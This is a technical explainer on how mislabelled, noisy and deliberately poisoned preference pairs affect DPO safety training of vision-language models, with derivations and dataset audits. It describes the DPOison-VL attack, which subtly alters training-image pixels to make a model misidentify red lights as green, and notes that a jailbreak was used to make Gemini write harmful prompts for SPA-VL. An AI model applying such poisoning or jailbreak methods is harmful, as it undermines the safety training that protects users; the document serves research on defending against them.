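# Noisy and poisoned preference data in the safety alignment of vision-language models

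## How preference pairs train a vision-language model, and how they go wrong

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and writes text. People use VLMs such as LLaVA, Qwen-VL and Google's Gemini to caption photographs, answer questions about pictures and moderate content. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ye, Rong and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design, in which a vision encoder turns the picture into numerical features and a connector converts those features into the form a language model uses for words. The language model then writes the reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

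Safety alignment trains a model to decline harmful requests while still answering ordinary ones. The language model in a vision-language model has often had some of this training already, but Ye and colleagues report that fine-tuning it to handle images tends to weaken the effect of that training. Developers can train for safety again using images, and one way is with preference pairs. A preference pair is an image, a prompt and two responses, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected".

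Those marks can be wrong. Labellers make mistakes, some pairs have no better answer, and an outsider who contributes data can deliberately add bad pairs. "Corrupted" data here means bad training data. It does not include blurred or doctored images shown to a finished model, which Ye and colleagues class separately as attacks on the inference phase.

### From two answers to an update

To make a preference pair, someone takes an image and a question, collects two answers from one or more models, and asks a judge which is better. The judge can be a person or another model. GPT-4V did most of the judging for *SPA-VL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a VLM safety dataset of 100,788 examples and the largest discussed here.

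To learn from such choices, a training method needs some assumption about how a judge's choice relates to the quality of the answers. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that each answer has a hidden score, its reward, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid m, q) = \sigma\big(r(m,q,y_w) - r(m,q,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

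Here $m$ is the image, $q$ the text prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $r$ the reward. The symbol $\succ$ means "beats", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of winning. With a reward gap of 1, the better response wins 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2, 88%. The formula therefore implies that, with a gap of 1, the weaker response wins 27% of the time even if every preference is recorded correctly.

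The older way to use this model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a separate network, called a reward model, to score each answer. They then use reinforcement learning to push the main model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method of that name (DPO) for text models. DPO needs no separate reward model.

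The derivation is short. For any reward $r$, the model that best trades reward against drift has a known form:

$$\pi(y \mid m,q) = \frac{1}{Z(m,q)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid m,q)\,\exp\!\big(r(m,q,y)/\beta\big)$$

In this formula $\pi(y \mid m,q)$ is the probability that the model gives to response $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same quantity for a frozen reference model (normally a copy from just before preference training), $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets how costly drift is, and $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solve for the reward and you get $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. Nobody can compute $Z$ cheaply, but it depends only on the image and the prompt, so it is the same for both answers in a pair and cancels when you subtract. What remains goes into the Bradley-Terry formula, and the negative logarithm of the result is the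 DPO loss. With the image written in, as Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *mDPO*, give it for VLMs, it reads:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l))\big)\Big], \qquad h_\theta(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid m,q)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with weights $\theta$; $h_\theta(y)$ is how far training has raised the log-probability of response $y$ above its value in the reference model; $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of pairs; and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. Each step computes four log-probabilities per pair, one for each response under each model, and adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the loss. This raises the probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one, and the adjustment is larger for pairs that the model currently ranks against their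 labels.

At the first step, $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the same model, so both values of $h_\theta$ are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69, for every pair in the dataset, whether its label is right, wrong or malicious. The loss therefore can't be used to distinguish these pairs until training has begun.

### Three margins

Most attempts to find bad pairs rely on a margin, the difference between a score for the chosen response and the same score for the rejected one. Three margins are in common use, and they are easy to confuse.

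The implicit margin is how much more the model in training favours the chosen response over the rejected one than the reference model does:

$$M_{\text{imp}} = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid m,q)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid m,q)}$$

This is the quantity inside the DPO loss, before multiplying by $\beta$. (Some papers include the $\beta$.) The external margin comes from a separate reward model with its own scores $r_{\text{ex}}$:

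$$M_{\text{ext}} = r_{\text{ex}}(m,q,y_w) - r_{\text{ex}}(m,q,y_l)$$

And the reference log-probability margin needs no preference training at all, only the starting model:

$$M_{\text{ref}} = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid m,q) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid m,q)$$

The implicit margin equals the trained model's log-probability gap minus $M_{\text{ref}}$. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) splits the DPO loss this way, and *ξ-DPO* (2026) writes the preference probability in the same form.

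Suppose the chosen response is a refusal with log-probability −40 under the reference model, and the rejected response is a harmful answer at −35. Then $M_{\text{ref}}$ is −5, which means the reference model gives the harmful answer a higher probability. Suppose that after training the refusal is at −38 and the harmful answer is at −45. The trained model's gap is +7, so the implicit margin is 7 − (−5) = 12. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value that both Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used for DPO, the number inside $\sigma$ is 1.2 and the loss on this pair has dropped from 0.69 to 0.26.

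The implicit and external margins are both supposed to measure how much better the chosen answer is, but they don't broadly agree. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, compared the two on UltraFeedback, a text-only preference dataset, and found a notably weak correlation. Some pairs with high implicit margins had strongly negative external ones. Implicit margins from two models of different sizes (1 and 3 billion parameters) did correlate strongly with each other. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025), also on text models, gives an example of a pair that counts as high quality by the external margin and low quality by the implicit one. A rule for keeping pairs with a large margin therefore needs to specify which margin to use.

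### One request, five faults

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the input is an image and a question asking for the most degrading and ageist way to mark someone's 28th birthday. Before safety training, LLaVA-1.5 suggests a card reading "You're 28" with a picture of a duck and explains why that would be insulting. After DPO on SPA-VL, the same model declines in three sentences. A version trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, also declines, then lists five kinder birthday ideas.

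Put the compliant answer and the short refusal together as a preference pair. The correct label makes the refusal "chosen".

A label flip can occur when an annotator clicks the wrong button or a script swaps two columns. A random flip is no more likely on the birthday question than on any other. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) puts the two responses in an order chosen without looking at the label. In its notation, $d$ is the DPO margin (including $\beta$) in that order, and $Y$ is +1 if the annotator picked the first response and −1 if they picked the second. The loss is $-\log \sigma(Yd)$, and a flip changes only the sign of $Y$. For the invented numbers above, the loss is 0.26 with the correct label and 1.46 with the flipped one. Continued training on the flipped pair would push the model back towards the duck card.

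A different trouble arises if the pair consists of the two refusals, the short one and the one with party ideas. Both are safe. Some people will like the extra help and others will find it beside the point. A dataset that records only a winner hides this, and Chen and colleagues note that most datasets either use a single rater or publish only the aggregated result. They also work out what perfect training would do if it had the true split of opinion. Writing $\alpha$ for the share of raters who favour $y_w$, the ideal model $\pi^*$ satisfies

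$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $x$ is the whole input. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the last factor is 1, so the ideal is to leave the odds between the two answers exactly where they were. At $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$ it is about 58. If you read a single vote as unanimity, $\alpha$ is 1 and the factor is infinite. A coin-toss pair with a confident label isn't a flip, strictly speaking, because there was no right answer to flip. It still pushes the model somewhere it had no reason to go.

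Zhang and colleagues discard ties, which should remove some of these. But a chosen response only has to be better than the rejected one, so it can still be unsafe. MD-Judge, an automatic safety classifier, flagged 11.7% of the chosen responses in SPA-VL's training set as unsafe, compared with 42.2% of the rejected ones.

Length and style can also decide the label. If the compliant answer were ten polished paragraphs with headings and the refusal a single curt line, a judge that favors thorough-looking answers would pick the compliant one, and the label would reflect polish instead of safety. SPA-VL's chosen responses are on average about a fifth longer than its rejected ones, so a model could partly satisfy the labels just by writing more. The difference in length alone doesn't prove that the judge was biased, since helpfulness was one of the criteria and a helpful answer often needs more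 words.

Unlike text-only preference data, VLM preference data can be mislabeled because the judge ignored the image. In the birthday case, the harm is entirely in the text, so a judge could label the pair correctly without looking at the picture. But if the prompt is "Help me write one of these for a colleague," the model should decline or steer towards something kinder when the picture shows a cruel card, and help when it shows a friendly one. A judge who reads only the text can't distinguish the two cases and will get one of them wrong.

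Correct labels don't fully solve this problem, because the model can ignore the image too. Wang and colleagues trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small VLM, on 10,000 preference pairs, then again with every image removed. On MMHalBench, a test of hallucination (describing things that aren't in the picture), the version trained without images did about as well, perhaps slightly better. To address this, they added a second loss that keeps the question and the good answer fixed and contrasts the original image with a cropped one. Bunny's MMHalBench score, on a scale from zero to six, was 2.11 before preference training, 2.28 after ordinary DPO and 2.96 with the full method, which also includes a term that stops the chosen answer's probability from falling. Later work, including *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), has kept the image contrast. These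 results are about hallucination, so they don't establish whether VLMs ignore the image to the same degree in safety training, though the birthday prompt shows how easily they could.

The last kind of bad pair is planted deliberately. In the crude version, someone contributes pairs in which the compliant answer is marked "chosen", perhaps only for requests about birthday cards, so that the model learns to comply on that subject. A reviewer who reads the pairs will catch this. The attack in *DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, 2026) escapes such a review because it leaves the questions, answers and labels correct and alters only the pixels of the training images, by amounts too small to notice. Ordinary DPO on those pairs then moves the model's answers on other, unaltered images towards one the attacker chose. In one task, the planted pairs showed green traffic lights, correctly labelled green, and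 the trained model then called red lights green. The tests cover misidentified people, cars and lights, but not refusals. The attack counts as corrupted training data because it edits images only before training.

### Noise that has a pattern

What separates these faults, for anyone trying to clean a dataset, is what the chance of a wrong label depends on. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), which concerns preferences between recorded sequences of behaviour and not between texts, gives a standard definition. Let $x$ be the example, $y$ its true label and $\hat{y}$ the recorded one. The flip rate is

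$$\eta_x = P(\hat{y} \neq y \mid x)$$

Random, or uniform, noise means $\eta_x$ is the same for every example. Experimenters like it because it is easy to simulate, for example by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in a random 20% of the pairs.

Real annotators are more likely to err on some pairs than others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models this in two stages, in which the label first follows the annotator's true intention and then flips with a probability that depends on the example. Close calls are probably the most prone to flipping. Deng and colleagues treat the recorded preference as the true reward gap plus an outside error, so an error is more likely to reverse the preference when the gap is narrow. To simulate this in text models, *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) takes normalised reward scores for the two answers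 and sets the flip rate to the smaller score divided by their sum. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give a rate of 10%, and equal scores give 50%. It then rescales the rates so that they average 20% or 40% across the dataset.

Noise can also depend on a feature unrelated to quality. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), again with text models, flips pairs according to response length, which builds a bias toward shorter responses into the data. This is more harmful than uniform noise at the same rate. Uniform flips favor no particular kind of response, so if fewer than half of the labels are wrong, a large enough dataset will still favor the better responses overall. Length-dependent flips create a consistent bias, which collecting more data from the same source doesn't remove.

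The noise rate, the share of pairs whose label is wrong, is a poor guide to the damage from deliberate poisoning, because an attacker picks the examples for their effect. With Jian and Yang's planted pairs, the noise rate is zero. The poison rate, the number of planted pairs as a share of the training data, is more useful, but studies divide by different totals, so their rates may not be comparable. Jian and Yang divide the number of planted pairs by the number of clean pairs.

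### What the tests measure

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases in which the model gives the harmful or attacker-chosen answer. Zhang and colleagues use harmful requests, with images in the MM-SafetyBench benchmark and as text alone in AdvBench, and count an unsafe reply as a success. Jian and Yang use clean photographs of the target and count the planted answer as a success, so the two studies' rates can't be meaningfully compared.

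Win rate is how often a judge prefers the model's answer to a baseline's. Chen and colleagues call human judgement the gold standard but costly, and they list biases in both human and machine judges. On SPA-VL's own helpfulness test, the win rate counts only questions where both answers are safe.

Refusal of harmless requests is the share of ordinary questions that a model wrongly declines. Any safety table should report it alongside ASR, because a model that refused everything would have a perfect ASR of zero. Task accuracy measures how well the model performs its other tasks, such as answering questions about photographs, reading text in images or identifying objects.

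Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. For a DPO-trained model, the score is the implicit reward, so a pair counts as correct when the implicit margin is positive. Reward accuracy also depends on the test labels. If 20% of them are flipped, a perfect model scores 80%.

High reward accuracy also doesn't mean that a model is more likely to give the preferred answer than the rejected one. In the earlier example, the refusal starts at −40 and the harmful answer at −35. If training moves them to −39 and −37, the implicit margin is +3 and reward accuracy counts the pair as a success, yet the harmful answer is still about seven times as probable as the refusal. Chen and colleagues measured how often the preferred answer is the more probable one, which they call ranking accuracy, and found it was below 60% for a range of preference-trained text models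 on common preference datasets.

The margin can also widen while the good answer becomes less likely. DPO rewards the difference between the two responses, so both can become less likely as long as the rejected one falls faster. If the refusal's log-probability falls from −40 to −45 while the harmful answer's falls from −35 to −60, the margin grows by 20, but the refusal becomes about 150 times less likely. Wang and colleagues saw the chosen response's likelihood drop like this in VLMs. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that, because probabilities must add up to one, the probability both responses lose goes to answers that appear in neither half of the pair.

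A lower training loss also doesn't guarantee a higher win rate. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) constructs cases in which a model with a lower DPO loss has a lower win rate. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate rise together early in training, while the model is still close to its reference, but move in opposite directions once the model is far from it.

The other cause of disagreement is that different tests use different inputs. Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 (7B) with DPO on 30,000 SPA-VL pairs, and its average ASR on MM-SafetyBench fell from 20.5% to 0.6%. Its score on VizWiz, a set of visual questions asked by blind people, rose from 54.0 to 57.0, but its F1 score on POPE, which tests whether the model invents objects, fell from 85.9 to 78.6. Zhang and colleagues describe general ability as not significantly reduced, which is fair for most of their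 eight benchmarks but understates the drop on POPE. Results for one model can differ even between two hallucination tests. When Wang and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 ordinary DPO, its hallucination rate on MMHalBench rose from 0.57 to 0.65, while the share of its responses with invented objects on Object HalBench fell from 54.7% to 49.0%.

Poisoning exploits this gap between tests. In Jian and Yang's traffic-light task, with Qwen3-VL-2B and a 2% poison rate, the model identified red lights as green 98.0% of the time, compared with 1.0% after clean training. Its score on GQA, a general visual question benchmark, fell from 57.6 to 56.9. Accuracy on real green lights rose from 90.2% to 97.2%, probably because the planted pairs included many green lights with the right answer.

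## What audits of preference datasets find

An audit of a preference dataset rechecks its labels, either by having people judge a sample of the pairs or by running another model over them. The audits of VLM data below come mostly from the people who built the datasets. The disagreement figures range from about 2% to nearly 30%, partly because the audits count different things.

### How SPA-VL got its labels

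Zhang and colleagues built SPA-VL without human labellers. They searched LAION-5B, a public collection of web images, for pictures matching 53 kinds of harm. Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision wrote an easy question about each picture, and Gemini 1.0 Pro turned it into a harder question and a statement. Because Gemini avoids writing harmful prompts, the researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt that bypasses a model's safety training. The resulting dataset has 93,258 training examples and 7,530 for validation and testing.

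The answers came from 12 sources: ten open models, Gemini, and a jailbroken Gemini used to supply bad answers. The safety classifier MD-Judge marked each answer safe or unsafe. The share marked unsafe ranged from 4.0% for QwenVL-Chat to 49.0% for the jailbroken Gemini, and Zhang and colleagues sorted the sources into five groups by this share. For each question, they drew two answers at random from different groups. Using varied sources seems to make the trained model safer. When they trained LLaVA-1.5 on about 10,000 pairs from only the three safest models, attacks that added a suffix to AdvBench requests succeeded 65.4% of the time, compared with 6.5% when they used all 12 sources.

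GPT-4V then compared the two answers for harmlessness and helpfulness twice, with the order swapped the second time. Zhang and colleagues kept a pair only if the same answer won both times. When GPT-4V refused to judge a pair because the material was too harmful, they used Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision instead.

### What the swap catches

Some judges favour whichever answer they see first. Such a judge picks a different answer after the swap, so the pair drops out. The swap also removes some random errors. Suppose the judge is right with probability $p$ each time, independently. The share of wrong labels among the pairs that survive is then

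$$\frac{(1-p)^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2}$$

At $p = 0.8$, 5.9% of the labels on which two queries agree are wrong, compared with 20% of labels from a single query. At $p = 0.5$, the error rate is still 50%, because two random guesses agree half the time, and half of those matching guesses are wrong.

GPT-4V's errors in the two orders are unlikely to be independent. If it mistakes a toy gun for a real one, it will probably do so in both orders. The same goes for a preference for longer answers, or a notion of harm that differs from the developers'. Swapping the order doesn't catch these errors because they don't depend on it.

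Gemini, the fallback judge, decides the pairs that GPT-4V found too harmful, but it also wrote some of the answers, so it may favor its own. In later evaluations, Zhang and colleagues noticed that GPT-4V tended to award itself the win rather than a tie when its answer and another model's were equally helpful. GPT-4V wrote none of the answers in the training set, so it could not have favored its own there.

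When answers from different safety groups are paired, the safer models also probably wrote most of the chosen answers. A model trained on these pairs could then learn those models' style as a shortcut. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), who trained a reward model for image tasks in *DT2IT-MRM*, raise this objection to MM-RLHF, a VLM preference set that people ranked by hand. The chosen answers in MM-RLHF often come from the stronger models, so human labelling doesn't remove the problem.

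### How often people agree with the labels

To check GPT-4V's choices, Zhang and colleagues had people judge 530 pairs of each question type. The human choice matched GPT-4V's on 96.7% of the easy questions, 97.7% of the hard questions and 93.8% of the hard statements. The average disagreement was 3.9%, which would be about 3,700 pairs if that rate held across the training set.

An earlier dataset, *VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024), had much lower agreement. GPT-4V rated answers to about 82,000 image prompts for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics. To save money, the researchers had it rate four answers on all three criteria in a single query. They then compared GPT-4V with human volunteers on 200 random pairs from the whole set and 200 from the red-teaming subset, whose prompts aim to provoke harmful answers.

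| VLFeedback sample | Two people agree | A person and GPT-4V agree |
|---|---|---|
| Whole set | 76% | 76% |
| Red-teaming subset | 69% | 71% |

GPT-4V disagrees with people about as often as they disagree with each other, and in that sense Li and colleagues are right to conclude that it can reliably stand in for human annotators. But this is a low standard, because the human labels may often be wrong themselves. If every pair had a right answer and two people made independent errors at the same rate $e$, they would disagree on $2e(1-e)$ of the pairs. A disagreement rate of 31% would then mean an $e$ of about 19%, or nearly one wrong safety label in five. The real error rate may be lower, since some of those pairs probably have no better answer. With only 200 pairs, each percentage has a margin of error of about six points.

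GPT-4V judged both datasets, so the gap between them probably comes more from the pairs than from the judge. The two answers in each SPA-VL pair came from models with different safety records, and Zhang and colleagues had already removed ties and inconsistent verdicts. Many of the close calls were therefore gone before people checked the labels. The 94–98% figure applies only to the pairs that remained and is weak evidence of how well GPT-4V would do on an unfiltered set.

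The labels in SPA-VL, a safety preference dataset, also leave room for dispute. Since 11.7% of the chosen answers and 42.2% of the rejected answers are unsafe, at least 46% of the pairs have two safe answers. The labels on those pairs mostly reflect helpfulness or taste.

### Length and style in synthetic pairs

Agreement figures can't detect a shortcut that people and models share. In *VAPR*, Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025) looked for such shortcuts by measuring the text in four synthetic VLM preference sets, none built mainly for safety. They measured the difference in token count between the chosen and rejected answers, and the number of word-level edits needed to turn one into the other (the Levenshtein distance).

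| Dataset | Average length gap (tokens) | Average edit distance (words) | Pairs where the rejected answer is longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HA-DPO | 18 | 49 | 59% |
| POVID | 16 | 30 | 76% |
| RLAIF-V | 15 | 62 | 55% |
| CSR | 27 | 97 | 62% |
| VaPR | 3 | 6 | 79% |

In all four older datasets, the rejected answer is longer in more than half of the pairs, so a model could score well by learning to be brief. In SPA-VL, the chosen answers are longer on average. Mixing datasets might cancel some of this length bias, but not reliably.

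Wadhawan and colleagues built the VaPR dataset in response, creating rejected answers by introducing errors into correct ones. They took existing question-and-answer data for training LLaVA, removed types that didn't suit the method (such as multiple choice) and sorted the rest into ten tasks. GPT-4o then received the question, the correct answer and instructions specific to the task, and changed only the key words. For example, it changed "four" to "six" in "There are four planes visible in the image". For tasks like colour and counting, a running list of overused substitutions kept GPT-4o from repeating them. The rejected answer is still longer in 79% of VaPR's pairs, but only by about one token.

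This construction also makes the label more trustworthy, because nobody has to judge which answer is better. The label still depends on the original answer being right. In a human check of 500 samples, 97% met the criteria for a good rejected answer.

After DPO on 30,000 VaPR pairs, average scores over ten benchmarks rose by 6.5% for LLaVA-1.5, 4.0% for Qwen2-VL and 1.5% for Qwen2.5-VL. The gains were smaller for the newer model families. The benchmarks cover reasoning, perception and hallucination, but not the refusal of harmful requests. When the open model Qwen3-32B replaced GPT-4o as the editor, the trained models reached 99% of the performance achieved with GPT-4o.

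Zhang, Zhao and colleagues doubt the value of rejected answers made by inserting errors, because they think a reward model learns the differences between edited and original text and then generalises poorly. They sample both answers from one model, so that the style matches, and have GPT-5.2 score them against a reference answer, once side by side and once separately. They keep a pair only if the two scorings agree. This controls for answer order and style, and the reference answer helps when the judge can't solve the problem alone. A reference answer is harder to write for safety data, since a harmful request can have many acceptable refusals.

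### What a "noise ratio" counts

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the noise in five well-known text preference datasets using Cleanlab, an open-source library that flags a label when a classifier confidently predicts a different one. The noise ratio is the share of items flagged.

| Text dataset | Who labelled it | Items | Estimated noise ratio |
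|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

Pan and colleagues read this as noise ranging from minor to severe. The two highest figures, for HH-RLHF and SHP, are somewhat doubtful because the method scores each answer as good or bad on its own. HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF come with ratings that can be turned into good and bad labels by setting a threshold, but HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two answers won. If every winner counts as good and every loser as bad, an excellent answer that lost to a slightly better one is labeled bad, and an accurate classifier will contradict that label even though nobody made a mistake. This may account for much of the jump from 6% to 39%.

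The lowest noise ratio, 1.44%, doesn't mean that the chosen answers were safe, because annotators only had to mark the safer answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports an audit of PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF with GPT-4o-mini as the safety classifier. The chosen answer was unsafe in 82.2% of 43,452 raw PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. In HH-RLHF, 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe. In one pair, the rejected answer refuses to give out a senator's home address, and the chosen answer is "Sure, what's your question?" Only 10,931 of the 92,840 pairs remained after filtering for a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one.

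A label can follow the annotation instructions perfectly and still train a model toward the wrong behavior. Rating helpfulness and harmlessness separately helps, and *SaFeR-VLM* (2025) reports that BeaverTails-V, an image dataset with 27,390 training examples, does this. But developers who pool datasets then have to reconcile different labeling schemes. *EviSafe* (2026), which draws on seven public VLM safety sets, found that some label answers as safe or unsafe, some give only preferences, and many have no label that fits its own four-way scheme.

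The text estimates don't carry over to image data, even as a rough guide, because a detector that reads only text misses the same errors as a judge who ignores the picture. *ContraSafe-VL* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides 10,115 cases where this matters, each of which keeps the question fixed and edits the image so that the request changes from safe to unsafe or the reverse. For example, a request for help planning an event may be harmless unless the picture shows a riot.

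ContraSafe-VL's own labels are still largely machine-made. Three models vote on whether each image and question is unsafe, which removes mistakes that one model makes alone but not those that most of them share. For the preferences, Qwen3.5-397B compares answers in both orders, and Wu and colleagues train two reward models on its judgments. The highest-scoring of nine answers becomes "chosen", and one of the other eight, picked at random, becomes "rejected". One time in eight, the rejected answer will be the runner-up, which may be almost as good as the chosen one.

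### Judges on safety items

Images also seem to make human labels less consistent. Noe, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese*, had two native speakers score answers from five VLMs on a five-point safety scale. Their agreement, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.81 for text-only prompts and 0.68 for matched prompts that used an image. Part of this drop may come from the answers themselves, since the open models gave shorter and vaguer ones when given an image.

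Some disagreement over labels comes from differences in the labelling rules. The English test suite that Noe and colleagues extended counts every refusal as safe. Their annotators scored some refusals as unsafe because the model did nothing to stop a dangerous act. For example, "I can't help with that" is not an adequate reply to someone who says they plan to jump in front of a train. A dataset built under one rule would look mislabelled under the other.

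Noe and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and Gemini-3-Flash as judges. Providing a reference answer brought their scores closer to the human scores, but their recall for unsafe answers remained limited, so they passed answers that people had marked unsafe. In preference data, this error is worse than flagging a safe answer, because it can put a harmful answer on the "chosen" side.

Multimodal RewardBench tests judges directly on pairs. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) describes it as 5,211 expert-annotated preference triplets in six domains, including safety. *Omni-Reward* (2025) reports scores on the benchmark's two kinds of safety item, bias and toxicity, where guessing would score about 50%. Llama-3.2-90B-Vision scored 52.0% on bias and 51.8% on toxicity, compared with 77.1% on visual questions. The 11-billion-parameter version scored 20.9% on bias. Unless many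 of its replies were unusable, it chose the wrong answer most of the time, and the swap would keep those errors if they were consistent.

These are older models, and reward models have improved since. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 80.5% across three benchmarks, including this one, against 75.2% for the previous best. That figure is an average over all subjects, so it doesn't show how well the new model judges safety. Safety also covers more than bias and toxicity. A judge could do well on both and still fail to detect that a polite, well-organised answer helps with a crime.

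Audits like these can estimate how common errors are and sometimes what kind they are. They can't establish how the errors affect a trained model, which also depends on which pairs are wrong and how training weights them. *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing* (2025) describes a small example from text data, the removal of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs in which MD-Judge rated the rejected answer much safer than the chosen one. The retrained model became noticeably safer, but the trade-off between safety and helpfulness did not necessarily improve.

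## What the mathematics predicts about flipped labels

You can work out by hand how a flipped label changes the DPO loss. All the published theory below concerns text models, but the algebra is the same when the input includes an image.

### The weight of one pair

Let $M$ be the implicit margin of a pair, measured in the correct direction, so that a positive $M$ means training has moved the model towards the better answer. If the label is right, the loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta M)$, and its gradient is

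$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta M)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid m,q) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid m,q)\big]$$

The bracket gives the direction of the update, and the reference model does not appear in it because that model is frozen. The factor $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta M)$ is the pair's weight. Every pair starts at $M = 0$ with weight $\beta/2$, and the weight falls as the model learns the pair.

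A flipped copy of the pair pushes the model in the opposite direction. Its weight is $\beta\,\sigma(\beta M)$, which rises as the model gets better, because the loss counts that improvement as a growing error on the flipped pair. At $\beta M = 2$, the correct pair has weight $0.12\beta$ and the flipped copy $0.88\beta$, so one flip cancels about seven correct labels. In *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) call this weighting aggressive and warn that it can amplify noise.

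Now suppose a share $e$ of the copies is flipped. The average push towards the better answer is

$$(1-e)\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta M) - e\,\beta\,\sigma(\beta M) = \beta\,\big(1 - e - \sigma(\beta M)\big)$$

At the first step the push equals $(1-2e)\,\beta/2$, which is $1-2e$ times its value without flips. It reaches zero when $\sigma(\beta M) = 1-e$, or equivalently when $\beta M = \ln\frac{1-e}{e}$.

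| Noise rate $e$ | First step, compared with clean data | $\beta M$ where the push stops | $M$ at that point if $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 2.20 | 22.0 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 1.39 | 13.9 |
| 0.4 | 20% | 0.41 | 4.1 |

When 10% of labels are flipped, the flipped pairs account for 10% of the total weight at the start, 45% at $\beta M = 2$, and 50% at the stopping point.

In the birthday-card example, the reference model gave the harmful answer a log-probability 5 higher than the refusal's. With 40% noise, the margin reaches only 4.1, so the harmful answer remains about 2.6 times as probable as the refusal. With 20% noise, the refusal becomes about 7,000 times as probable as the harmful answer.

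*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* checks the stopping point in a toy experiment that trains on a single pair for 5,000 steps, with labels drawn at 20% or 40% noise. Under the ordinary loss, the model's preference for the better answer converged towards $1-e$.

These numbers assume that every careful labeller would pick the same answer. Liang and colleagues drop that assumption. If $P^*$ is the true probability that the first answer wins, DPO on flipped labels settles at a probability $P$ given by

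$$P - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)\,\big(P^* - \tfrac12\big)$$

A reward gap of 1 gives a preference probability of $P^* = 73\%$, and flipping 20% of the labels reduces this to 64%. Liang and colleagues conclude that DPO isn't noise-tolerant, which is right about the probabilities, but the order of the two answers stays the same as long as the flip rate $e$ is below one half.

### If the model can memorise labels

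The stopping point exists only because correct and flipped copies share one margin. Real datasets have few exact copies, so in practice similar pairs share a margin. When the model learns something about insulting birthday cards, its margin moves on all of them. The calculation therefore assumes that the model can't learn any one pair separately from similar pairs.

A model that can memorise the training data can fit each pair's margin separately, so other pairs don't counteract a flipped label. The loss on each pair keeps falling as the margin in favour of its recorded label grows, so training keeps widening that margin even when the label is wrong. The flipped pairs lose their extra weight in the gradient as the model learns them, and the training loss approaches zero despite the wrong labels. The harm on new inputs depends on how far each memorised error spreads, which can't be determined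 from the gradient formula.

*When Human Preferences Flip* cites evidence that neural networks learn general patterns first and individual errors later, and its training schedule relies on that order. If the same holds for DPO on VLMs, the shared-margin account describes early training better than late training.

One might hope to catch flipped pairs early by their high loss. Liang and colleagues worked out when this is guaranteed to work. Take a correctly labelled pair and a flipped one, and let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be the true probabilities of their correct labels. For the flipped pair to be sure of having the higher loss, the model's preference probabilities must be within $\delta$ of their final values, where

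$$\delta < \frac{1-2e}{2}\,\big(P_1 + P_2 - 1\big)$$

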